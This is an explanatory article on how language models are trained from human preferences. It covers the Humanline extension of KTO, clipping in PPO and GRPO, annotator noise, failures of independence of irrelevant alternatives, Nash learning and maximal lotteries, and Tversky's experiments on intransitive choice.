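Ethayarajh and colleagues do not claim that KTO is the best loss for every purpose. Different settings may call for different value functions, and Ethayarajh contrasts a financial advice bot with a character in a video game. The slides also list the form of a value function for language as an open problem, since Kahneman and Tversky derived theirs from gambles over money. KTO borrows only the value function from prospect theory and has no counterpart to the theory's probability weights.

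## Extending the case to how people perceive probability

Ethayarajh and colleagues left probability weighting out of KTO because people never see a language model's full probability distribution. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) added it back in *Humanline*. They suppose that people still form an impression of what a model is likely to write and distort that impression much as Tversky and Kahneman's students distorted the odds of winning money.

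They use this idea to explain why online training usually works better than offline training. In online, on-policy training, the current policy keeps writing new outputs, a reward model or a program scores them, and the policy learns from the scores. In offline, off-policy training, the usual setting for DPO and KTO, the policy learns from a fixed set of outputs, often written by other models. Online training is slower and less stable, so developers would like to know where its advantage comes from.

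### From perceived outputs to fresh samples

The argument begins with the utility of a model to a person,

$$u(Z;\omega) = \sum_{z} \omega(z)\, v(z)$$

As in KTO, the outcome $z$ of an output is the log-ratio of its probabilities under the policy and the reference model, and $v$ is the value function. The weight $\omega(z)$ replaces the objective probability, so utility is an average over outputs, weighted by how likely the person thinks the model is to produce each one.

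If the training data follow some other distribution $Q$, the resulting estimate of utility is wrong by at most

$$|u(Z;\omega) - u(Z;Q)| \le \|v\|_\infty \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\omega \,\|\, Q)}$$

where $\|v\|_\infty$ is the largest size that $v$ can reach. For KTO's value function, which stays below 1 by default, a divergence of 0.02 keeps the error under 0.2. The bound needs a value function with a limit. Liu and colleagues write that prospect theory's has one, but the power function in Definition 3.1 of their own paper grows forever. The bound also says nothing about whether a smaller error leads to a better policy.

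The next premise is that $\omega$, like the weights in Tversky and Kahneman's die example, gives more weight to extreme outcomes than to moderate ones. For text, an extreme outcome is an output whose probability is far higher or far lower under the policy than under the reference model. Liu and colleagues assume that the curve for money has the same shape for text, and they list this assumption among the paper's limitations. They say that measuring perceived probabilities over so many possible outputs is intractable.

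If $\omega$ is a distorted version of the current policy's probabilities, fresh samples from that policy will roughly follow $\omega$, and other data may differ from it more. For example, if a weaker model wrote the good answers in a dataset, those answers are more typical of that model than of the current policy. Their log-ratios therefore tend to be low, and the dataset contains too few of the large gains that a person would expect. Data from a stronger model contain too many large gains.

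The only formal result in this part of the paper is the bound, which doesn't compare one source of data with another. The comparison rests on illustrative curves, although the abstract presents this step as proved. The comparison also depends on whose outputs people have in mind. An annotator who has spent a week reading outputs from an older version of the model might have an impression closer to the old data.

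### Clipping as biased sampling

Fresh samples still follow the policy's literal probabilities, without the distortion. To add it, Liu and colleagues use rejection sampling, a standard way to imitate a distribution that is hard to sample from. One draws from an available source and throws away some of the draws at random, so that the rest have the desired proportions. Here the source is the reference model, and the rule discards a token $y_t$ when

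$$\rho_t < M B, \qquad B \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\gamma, 1)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the policy, given the text before it, divided by the same probability under the reference model, $M$ is an upper bound on this ratio, $\gamma$ is the parameter of the weighting curve, and $B$ is a random number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 1$, every value of $B$ is equally likely, and this is ordinary rejection sampling. A lower $\gamma$ makes small values of $B$ more common, so more tokens survive. With $M = 4$ and the students' median $\gamma$ of 0.61, a token with a ratio of 1 survives 43% of the time instead of 25%. A token with a ratio of 0.5 survives 28% of the time instead of 12.5%.

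In cumulative prospect theory, the weight of a good output depends on the total probability of all the better ones. Liu and colleagues make a large simplification in their derivation by treating that total as negligible, which leaves a weight of about $p^\gamma$ for an output with probability $p$. This is convenient because $p^\gamma$ splits into one factor per token, but the weight now depends on how rare an output is and no longer on how good or bad it is. The rule also distorts nothing when the policy and the reference model are identical, because every token then has a ratio of 1 and the same chance of survival, so the survivors follow the policy's literal probabilities.

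For training, Liu and colleagues add a second test that discards a token when the inverse ratio is too low, because a person's impression may come from either the current policy or the previous one. Discarded tokens no longer contribute to the gradient, but they stay in the text because replacing them one by one could make it incoherent. The full procedure is called humanline sampling.

The link to existing methods runs through the clipping in PPO, which stops encouraging a change once a token's probability has moved too far, and in its simpler relative GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. GRPO samples a group of outputs for each prompt and scores them. An output's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers to a maths problem are right and the scores are 1 and 0, each right answer has an advantage of 1 and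 each wrong one −1. For a token with ratio $r$ and advantage $A$, the core of the objective is

$$\min\big(rA,\; \mathrm{clip}(r,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

Liu and colleagues prove that the clipped term is a limiting case of humanline sampling. They let both parameters of each Beta distribution grow without limit, so the random number $B$ converges to its mean. The two tests then become a fixed range, and tokens outside it have no effect on the gradient. With the right constants, the range is $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$.

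This limit is far from the human curve, though. With $\gamma = 0.61$, $B$ averages 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.30. In the limit, $B$ is constant, and the parameter that began as $\gamma$, which is at most 1 in the original rule, has gone to infinity. So clipping and the human distortion both belong to one flexible family of rules, which is a much weaker claim than that clipping reproduces the distortion. The direction is also puzzling, because people give extreme outcomes too much weight, while clipping ignores the tokens with the most extreme ratios.

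### Two changes to the training loop

If PPO and GRPO succeed because they imitate how people perceive probability, then developers could use data from any source and build that imitation into the loss. Liu and colleagues do this with two changes that work for any loss with a policy and a reference model.

Humanline syncing copies the policy's weights into the reference model every $k$ steps. The program makes the copy after computing the loss but before updating the policy, so with $k = 1$ the reference model is always one update behind. The rationale is that people's standards change as the model does.

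Humanline clipping restricts each token's ratio to a range before the loss is computed. Liu and colleagues mostly use 0.22 to 4.48, which corresponds to log-ratios from −1.5 to 1.5. Suppose a four-token answer has log-ratios of 0.2, −0.1, 2.3 and 0.4. DPO would normally sum these to get 2.8. With clipping, the third token counts as 1.5, so the total is 2.0, and the update no longer directly changes that token's probability.

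GRPO then clips a second time in its own objective. The humanline clipping still matters because the minimum in that objective sometimes selects the unclipped term. If a token in a bad answer has become five times as probable, ordinary GRPO still pushes its probability back down, but the humanline variant does not.

Liu and colleagues found the range by trial, not by measuring $\gamma$. The choice made little difference, since five settings gave DPO win rates between 22.6% and 24.8%, most of them within one standard error of the best.

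### What happened in the experiments

The main experiment trained Llama3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A reward model called ArmoRM scored the outputs in place of human annotators. In the offline condition, these were a fixed set of outputs scored in advance. In the online condition, the policy generated eight outputs for each prompt in a round of 1,024 prompts, and the program paired the highest-scoring output with the lowest-scoring one. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained models' answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. The appendices contain no human evaluation either, so this theory of human perception has been tested only with automated judges.

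| Win rate (%) | Offline | Offline with humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, length-controlled | 18.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 |
| DPO, raw | 16.1 | 20.2 | 23.0 |
| KTO, length-controlled | 17.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 |
| KTO, raw | 14.1 | 14.7 | 19.5 |
| GRPO, length-controlled | 15.5 | 25.2 | 25.1 |
| GRPO, raw | 12.6 | 18.1 | 18.8 |

The length-controlled rates correct for the judge's bias toward long answers. By this measure, the online rates are 1.3 to 1.6 times the offline ones, and the humanline variants close the gap. Humanline KTO's raw rate is barely higher than offline KTO's, perhaps partly because its answers were 19% shorter than online KTO's. When Google's Gemma2-9B generated the training outputs instead, humanline KTO had a raw rate of 20.3%.

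The source of the data mattered more for a larger model, Gemma2-27B, which Liu and colleagues trained with DPO. When the training data came from Llama3-8B, the humanline variant raised the length-controlled rate from 48.6% to 56.3%, well short of the 66.5% from online training. When the data came from Gemma2-9B, the length-controlled rate reached 67.5%, although the raw rate was 61.4%, compared with 74.2% from online training. Liu and colleagues stress that their method cannot make up for poor data. They suggest checking how probable the outputs are under the starting model, because training on the least probable quarter gave significantly worse results.

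Syncing produced most of the improvement, although it is less closely connected to probability weighting than clipping is. Without syncing, performance fell to roughly the offline level, but syncing without clipping was still not competitive with online training. The rationale for syncing is a moving reference point, which belongs to the value function, and syncing does not distort probabilities.

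The theory also implies that humanline clipping should improve online training, because fresh samples lack the human distortion. The clipping added 0.3 percentage points for KTO, 1.9 for DPO and 1.1 for GRPO. Liu and colleagues expected a small effect, since online data are already close to the perceived distribution. But the standard error of a single DPO win rate was about 1.4 points, so these gains are hard to distinguish from noise.

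The humanline variant trained more than six times faster than online GRPO. It took about twice as long as plain offline GRPO, while online GRPO took over 12 times as long. The online runs did not generate text and train at the same time, which large developers often do, so the advantage could be smaller in practice.

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on mathematics, using a program that rewarded correct answers and proper formatting. One GRPO run was online, sampling new answers at every step. Another sampled 64 times as many answers once every 64 steps, for the same total, and did significantly worse. With the humanline changes, sampling every 64 steps matched the online run, at 59.3% on the MATH500 test problems. The humanline run needed a $k$ of 12 to 24, because syncing at every step made the reward collapse.

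A program judged these answers, as in *Step-KTO*, so there was no human perception for the loss to match. Liu and colleagues concede that human utility seems irrelevant here, but suggest that perceptual biases may still help because the model reasons in human language. A simpler possible explanation is that syncing and clipping keep training stable on old data, regardless of the source of the rewards.

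### Explanations without perception

Liu and colleagues presented the experiments at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026, and nobody seems to have independently replicated them. Several other groups have since studied clipping and old data, and their explanations don't involve perception.

Clipping was originally meant to keep the new policy inside a trust region, a neighbourhood of the old policy in which theory guarantees improvement. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it does this badly, because one token's ratio is a noisy measure of how far the whole distribution has moved. A token that goes from a probability of 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100, so PPO clips it, though hardly any probability has moved. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves far more probability, but its ratio is 0.81, so it can go unclipped.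 Qi and colleagues replaced the ratio test with an estimate of the divergence between the two distributions, and training became more stable and efficient than with GRPO. If clipping works because it recovers a bias in how people perceive probability, as the perceptual account holds, this result is awkward, although their main example, a mathematics contest, has no human judge.

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, used older data than the humanline experiments did, making 1,024 updates between rounds of sampling. The usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 clipped so many tokens that learning stalled. A range of 0 to 5 restored the early progress, but training later collapsed. Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to low-scoring answers containing a token that the policy had already made extremely improbable. GRPO kept adjusting the tokens after it, in a context the policy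 would almost never produce. Once the program skipped such answers, the method matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models. The range is close to humanline's 0.22 to 4.48, but Tian and colleagues used it because a wider range preserves more of the useful gradient.

Ordinary clipping may be enough when the data are less stale. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with about a billion parameters learned from answers up to 32 updates old with no measurable loss of accuracy, as long as the program clipped the ratios. Without clipping, accuracy fell by 3.5 to 6.3 percentage points. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mroueh et al., 2026) also reports that off-policy GRPO matches or beats the on-policy version. But *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) found that accuracy dropped for GRPO and two related methods as the number of updates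 per batch rose from 4 to 16, so how much old data reduces accuracy varies with the setup.

There are other explanations for why online training performs better. According to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), each update lets the policy generate data that better cover the outputs it needs to learn about, which reduces the error of the next update. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, closed the gap between offline and online training by training an explicit preference model and transferring its judgments to the policy. This performed comparably to repeated rounds of DPO with about 42% less training time.

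Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human* nonetheless reports Ethayarajh as saying that GLM-5, a Chinese coding model, recently used a combination of online and humanline alignment. The techniques do overlap. For training on agent tasks, *GLM-5* (2026) describes regularly refreshing the copy of the model that generates text and excluding tokens whose ratios fall outside a set range. But the paper gives stability as the reason for excluding tokens, and compares the exclusion to IcePop, a technique for coping with small numerical differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model.

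## The case for fitting choices without a theory of bias

A developer can accept that annotators are inconsistent and still see no need for prospect theory. If the inconsistencies are mostly random, more data will average them out. If they aren't, the developer can stop assuming that each output has a single worth and learn how often people prefer one output to another. Neither approach requires explaining why people make the choices they do, or depends on a curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to gambles over money.

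### Noise that averages out

Suppose the short rice answer, A, has a reward 1 higher than the long one, B, so that under the Bradley-Terry model each annotator has a 73% chance of preferring A. The share who pick A will usually fall within nine percentage points of 73% among 100 annotators, and within one point among 10,000. The random variation is useful because if everybody picked A every time, the data would show which answer was better but not by how much, and the fitted lead would grow without limit.

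Careless clicks do little harm to the ranking. If raters accidentally click the wrong answer one time in ten, A's share falls from 73% to 68% and its fitted lead falls from 1 to 0.78. The order reverses only when more than half the clicks are wrong.

Some annotators differ from the rest in lasting ways, and a richer model can give each of them their own terms:

$$p_j(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(s_j\,[r(A) - r(B)] + b_j\,[\ell(A) - \ell(B)]\big)$$

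Here $s_j$ is how closely annotator $j$ follows the common reward $r$, and $b_j$ is their personal taste for length $\ell$. Suppose A leads by 1 in reward, B is one unit longer, $s_j$ is 1 and $b_j$ is 1.5. Under the model, this annotator picks B 62% of the time, so a vote for B is only weak evidence that A has the lower reward. A hierarchical version assumes that the personal terms come from a common distribution, which pulls the estimates for annotators with few labels towards the group average.

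These terms can capture one person's quirks but can't separate a shared bias from a shared value. If everyone prefers longer responses, that preference fits equally well in $r$ or in the $b_j$ terms, so somebody has to decide that length doesn't count.

The differences between annotators can also be impossible to recover. Raheja and Pochhi report a proof that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the types of annotator in a population, and that rankings of at least three outputs are necessary. For example, suppose half the people in one population rank three outputs in the order A, B, C and the other half in the order C, B, A, while in another population all six possible orders are equally common. Both populations split evenly on every pair, so their pooled comparisons look identical. But B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of a third of the second. Knowing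 which choices came from the same person would also help tell these two populations apart, since anyone in the first who prefers A to B also prefers B to C.

Averaging is also limited by how training uses the result. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, point out that a policy trained against a learned model can come to favour whatever that model overrates, which amplifies the model's errors instead of averaging them out. Even if the errors in a fitted reward are positive as often as negative, the highest-scoring of a thousand candidate answers probably owes part of its lead to a positive error.

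One proposed way to spend an annotation budget without a theory of the annotator is to find where preference models make errors and ask people for more labels there. One language model writes an answer, and a second writes a rival answer that makes several preference models disagree as much as possible. In small experiments with a synthetic judge, this method found more comparisons that the preference models got wrong.

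### Changing the question instead of the model

If people don't choose as the model assumes, a developer can also try to change how they choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a driving game on a grid. The vehicle loses 1 point per move and gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these values, then compared pairs of short stretches of driving.

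The experiment compared two main models of choice. People prefer the stretch that collects more points under the partial-return model, and the stretch that departs less from the best possible play under the regret model. Suppose the destination is six moves away and the best achievable total is 44. One vehicle drives three moves straight towards it and scores −3. Another uses its three moves to pick up two coins, scores −1, and ends up seven moves away, so it can finish with a total of at most 42. The partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the coin collector, while the regret model predicts that they will prefer the direct route, because it has given up nothing and the coin collector has given up 2 points.

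Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three interventions: displaying each stretch's partial return or regret on the screen, training people to calculate it, and changing only the wording of the question. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

| Intervention | Target model | People (intervention/control) | Did choices move towards the target? |
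|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic on screen | Partial return | 39/42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Statistic on screen | Regret | 43/42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10/10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10/10 | No |
| New wording | Partial return | 9/9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) |
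| New wording | Regret | 9/9 | Not significantly |

Displaying the statistic is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate it would already know the reward. Training and rewording are practical. In most conditions, the rewards learned from the altered choices produced near-optimal driving more often than those from the control group, but they did worse after training on partial return in the same game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people who learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a new game were tired.

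Rewording the question had less predictable effects when the game included tunnels with random exits. Neither new question moved people significantly towards its intended model, and one moved them significantly towards the other model.

The groups were small, and no participants judged text. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most language model training concerns single responses, for which their models of choice largely coincide, and they expect the approach to matter more for long tasks with many steps. A more serious limitation is that participants had learned the point values beforehand. When their choices changed, the experimenters could reasonably say that participants were expressing the same values differently. An annotator asked "Which answer better protects the reader from food poisoning?" will probably pick the short rice answer more often than one asked for a simple preference.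 But that annotator has no assigned point values, so we can't tell whether the new question measures the same values more accurately or replaces them with the developer's.

### One short answer against three long ones

More data and better questions won't help if the model is wrong about how a choice depends on the other options. The first assumption to check is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which produces the red bus and blue bus puzzle. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu and colleagues give a text version of the puzzle, in which each message is a guess at a person's favourite pet. Adding "feline" to "dog" and "cat" cuts the predicted share for "dog" from a half to a third.

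Xu and colleagues then tested the effect on a real reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The prompt was "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly, and GPT-4 tended to add information about Oppenheimer. There were two training sets of 800 queries each. Each query in the first set came with one answer from each model, and each query in the second came with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70%. It picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both sets.

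The reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test comparisons. Accuracy fell below 50%, which is worse than guessing, when the model was trained on sets of four, and it tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher.

If 70% of people prefer the GPT-4 style and have no preference among the three GPT-4 answers, each of those answers wins about 23% of the time, while the single GPT-3.5 answer wins 30% of the time. A model with one reward per answer has to give the more frequent winner the higher reward, so it puts the GPT-3.5 answer ahead by $\log(0.30/0.233) \approx 0.25$. It therefore predicts that 56% of people would choose the GPT-3.5 answer over a single GPT-4 answer, when only 30% would. The model ranks the GPT-4 answers higher only if more than 75% of people prefer that style, because each GPT-4 answer gets only a third of those people's choices.

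Usually the mix of answers varies from query to query. Suppose each query has $n$ answers, and each answer has the majority's favourite style with probability $\zeta$. With enough data, the fitted reward ranks the minority's style first whenever the majority's share of the population is below

$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^{n}}{1 - \zeta^{n} - (1-\zeta)^{n}}$$

With four answers per query and $\zeta = 0.8$, this threshold is 66%. The better the model already is at producing answers most people like, the more those answers split the vote. With two answers per query, the formula gives exactly 50% for any $\zeta$, so the majority's style always wins. Xu and colleagues therefore concede that the flaw is not pronounced in the standard method, which fits a reward to pairwise comparisons and then trains the policy on it.

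They suggest that converting larger queries into pairs might help, but the most obvious conversion, which pairs the winner with each loser, doesn't help in this example. When the GPT-3.5 answer wins, it beats the GPT-4 style three times. When a GPT-4 answer wins, it beats the GPT-3.5 style only once, because the other two losers are also from GPT-4. The GPT-3.5 style therefore wins $3 \times 0.3 = 0.9$ comparisons per query and loses 0.7, which again gives it a 56% win rate. A full ranking of the four answers would give three comparisons between the styles every time and recover the correct 70% for the GPT-4 style.

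Comparing outputs in pairs doesn't protect every method either. Inclusive learning treats the policy's probability for an output as that output's reward, so that the policy reflects the variety of people's tastes. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea with ten equivalent wordings to one with a hundred. To match their choices, the policy must make each wording of the popular idea 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the other. The popular idea gets a total probability of $15/115$, or 13%. Xu and colleagues expect inclusive learning to favour long answers, because there are more ways to word them.

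None of these failures shows that annotators are biased, and the noisy utility model can be repaired. It wrongly gives each answer independent noise, as if someone who likes one GPT-4 answer were no more likely to like the next. If we instead assume two types of people, one that prefers short answers and one that prefers long ones, the model predicts that 30% will choose the short answer however many long ones are offered. But psychologists have reported "decoy" effects, in which adding an option makes another option more popular, and no random utility model can explain these.

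### Learning who beats whom

A more radical response is to stop fitting scores. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train a preference model that reads a prompt and two outputs together and predicts the chance $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)$ that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. These chances don't have to be consistent with any ranking of the outputs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the transitivity built into score-based models a decisive disadvantage, because real feedback may contain cycles.

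Preferences pooled across people can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose three people rank three answers about rice from best to worst. The first ranks them brief, detailed, chatty; the second ranks them detailed, chatty, brief; and the third ranks them chatty, brief, detailed. Two of the three prefer brief to detailed, two prefer detailed to chatty, and two prefer chatty to brief.

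Without scores, there is no highest reward to aim for. Munos and colleagues look instead for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\; \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$$

A preference model can define a game in which two policies each write an answer and the model picks the winner. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing policy. The game is symmetric, so the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) states this guarantee for a population in which each user has their own ranking of the outputs.

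With three outputs, one can solve the game by hand. Suppose people's preferences are as follows:

| Chance that people prefer the row to the column | Brief | Detailed | Chatty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 50% | 60% | 35% |
| Detailed | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Chatty | 65% | 30% | 50% |

Let the policy produce the three answers with probabilities $b$, $d$ and $c$. At equilibrium, no opponent can beat it by always giving the same answer, so its expected margin over 50% must be zero against each one:

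$$\begin{aligned} \text{against brief:}&\quad -0.10\,d + 0.15\,c = 0\\ \text{against detailed:}&\quad 0.10\,b - 0.20\,c = 0\\ \text{against chatty:}&\quad -0.15\,b + 0.20\,d = 0 \end{aligned}$$

The second equation gives $b = 2c$ and the first gives $d = 1.5c$. The probabilities must sum to one, so $c = 2/9$, $d = 3/9$ and $b = 4/9$. The policy gives the brief answer 44% of the time, the detailed one 33% and the chatty one 22%. In any cycle of three, each answer's share is proportional to the margin between the other two.

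A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same preferences, with equal numbers of each comparison, instead scores the detailed answer 0.2 above the other two, which tie. A policy with a small enough $\beta$ will then give the detailed answer almost every time, although 60% of people prefer the brief one.

The fit also depends on which comparisons the developer happened to collect. If the comparisons between detailed and chatty answers are missing, the chatty answer gets the highest reward, but if those between chatty and brief answers are missing, the brief answer does. Munos and colleagues make the general point that a reward measures an output against the others in the training data, while a preference model takes both outputs as input and is much less sensitive to where they came from.

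They also show how abruptly a reward-maximising policy can change. In their example, the combined preferences of three groups of people form a cycle among three answers. The best policy for the fitted reward always gives the first answer if the first group makes up slightly less than a third of the population, and always gives the second if that group makes up slightly more. The equilibrium policy gives each answer with a probability close to a third in both cases.

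The stable equilibrium settles a disagreement fairly across a population, but it doesn't adjust to the individual user. Each user receives one answer, not a mixture, so in the rice example someone who likes brief answers will still get a detailed or chatty one more than half of the time.

### An old voting rule

Political scientists and economists know this solution as a maximal lottery, a voting rule from the 1960s. For each pair of options, the rule takes the number of voters who prefer the first and subtracts the number who prefer the second. It then chooses a set of probabilities over the options that no other set would beat on average by these margins. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that Nash learning has the same target, provided that people who are indifferent choose at random.

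Some useful theorems follow from this connection. If one option beats every other in a head-to-head vote, the lottery always selects it. Adding near-copies of an option doesn't change the other options' chances of being selected. By contrast, standard reward learning behaves like the Borda count, which ranks options by their total number of head-to-head wins.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues demonstrated the difference with 2,048 synthetic comparisons of favourite colours. Two of five imaginary voters ranked red above green above blue, and three ranked blue above red above green. Blue beats each other colour by three votes to two, but red has 7 wins to blue's 6 because everyone prefers it to green. When they trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with PPO, it answered "red" almost every time. When they trained it with a self-play method that aims at the maximal lottery, it answered "blue".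 With green removed, the PPO-trained model also answered "blue". When the preferences formed a three-way cycle, the PPO-trained model settled on one arbitrary colour, while the self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time.

All of these data were pairwise, so comparing options in pairs does not protect standard methods from every irrelevant option. In Xu and colleagues' example, both groups of people cared only about style, and the larger group's favourite won. Green matters here because some voters ranked it between the other two colours.

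One can still defend red because it is nobody's last choice, while blue is the last choice of two voters in five. A developer who mainly wants to avoid answers that people dislike might prefer the Borda count. The comparisons also don't record how strongly anyone feels. Choosing between the two rules requires a view about fairness, which can't be derived from the choice data.

### Gains and costs in practice

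A preference model that reads outputs in pairs is expensive. Comparing eight candidates takes 28 readings, against eight for a reward model, and the result can depend on which output comes first. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by giving each output a vector $v$ instead of a single number. The score for $y_i$ against $y_j$ is

$$s(y_i \succ y_j) = \langle R\,v_i,\; v_j \rangle$$

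where $R$ turns a two-dimensional vector by 90 degrees and the logistic function converts the score into a probability. Swapping the two outputs flips the sign of the score. Three vectors of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, produce a perfect cycle in which each output beats the next 70% of the time. If every vector has the form $(r, 1)$, the score reduces to $r_i - r_j$, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Larger vectors can represent more complicated patterns. On artificial cycles, this general preference model was almost perfectly accurate, while a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing.

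On ordinary data the advantage is small. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared both models with a hybrid that adds a scalar reward to the cyclic score. All three learned from the same 80,000 comparisons and then had to pick the best outputs in RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models.

| Average accuracy (%), best setting | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
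| Bradley-Terry | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| General preference model | 56.4 | 70.1 |
| Hybrid | 57.6 | 71.0 |

For the larger model, dropping the single score did not improve results, and restoring it alongside the cyclic part improved them by less than a point. A test of picking the best outputs is poorly suited to detecting cycles, because a model can do well on it with a good ranking alone. Still, the result gives little reason to think that cycles are a major problem in the data developers normally use.

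The hybrid did better when Huang and colleagues used it to train policies. With the smaller preference model, its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with an AI judge, was 46.8%, against 40.9% for Bradley-Terry and 42.1% for the general preference model. This version, which produced the most successful policy, also used a new training schedule that gives the cyclic part less weight than the scalar part. The cyclic part has no weight in the first round and a weight of 0.42 in the third, when the scalar part has a weight of 1.58.

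Simple self-play algorithms can circle around the equilibrium, so that only the average of all past policies converges, and storing every past version of a large model is impractical. Munos and colleagues therefore have each policy play against a blend of itself and the initial model. They also penalise divergence from a reference model, as in RLHF. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this penalty gives the game exactly one equilibrium. Munos and colleagues prove that the final policy converges to it when policies are simple enough to write out as a table of probabilities, but there is no such proof for neural networks. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) pursues the same goal with a different update rule.

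In summarisation, one version of Nash learning beat an RLHF model 59.8% of the time, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the field. PaLM 2 Large, another Google model, judged the summaries.

A more recent test shows that a working system can leave out much of the theory behind it. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) independently rebuilt the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization. In each round, the policy writes several answers, GPT-4o scores them along with its own answer, and the policy trains with the DPO loss on pairs whose scores are far apart. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B.

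Those gains are large, but they are weak evidence about intransitive preferences. GPT-4o gives every answer a score, and preferences derived from scores can't form a cycle. Tsai and colleagues describe the procedure as an iterative form of DPO and say that the theory's guarantees do not apply to it. Leaving out GPT-4o's own answers lowered the result by 6 to 10 points, as did each of two other changes, so part of the improvement came from having a stronger teacher. GPT-4o was also the judge, and every result comes from a single run. The team's versions of two rival methods performed worse than the untrained model, so there is no fair comparison with them.

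Even a perfect equilibrium would only be as meaningful as the choices used to find it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues' proof allows for people who are indifferent between answers, provided they choose at random. If these people tend to click the first answer, the developer has to shuffle the order. Maura-Rivero and colleagues leave open whether showing someone two pieces of text is a realistic way to learn what they prefer.

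## The case that many judgments do not record a stable preference

The methods described so far treat an annotator's choice as evidence of a preference that existed before anyone asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *Position* that annotators sometimes have no opinion about the text, and at other times form one from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude, and psychologists call a judgment formed on the spot a constructed preference.

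The argument draws on decades of experiments in which people's answers changed with things that should have made no difference. Most of those experiments used bets, brands or survey questions. Some of the effects carry over to judgments of chatbot answers better than others, and for some hardly anyone has checked.

### Choices that run in a circle

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) set out to produce cycles in individual people's choices. His idea came from a sensible-sounding rule for hiring. An employer wants the most intelligent applicant but knows that test scores are unreliable, so the employer hires the more experienced applicant when two scores are within three points of each other. An annotator could judge answers the same way. Suppose three answers score 2, 3 and 4 for accuracy and 6, 4 and 2 for clarity, and the annotator goes by accuracy only when the gap is more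 than one point. The first answer beats the second on clarity, the second beats the third on clarity, and the third beats the first on accuracy.

Tversky tested this with five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

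Each card showed a gamble's prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in the odds were easy to ignore. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a screening session, and Tversky kept the eight who showed signs of a cycle. Over five weekly sessions, these eight compared every pair of gambles 20 times. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, and the cycles were statistically significant for five of them by Tversky's test.

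In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants, and again none realised that their choices were intransitive. One student saw the record and assumed it was a mistake. When Tversky explained the rule, the same student called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

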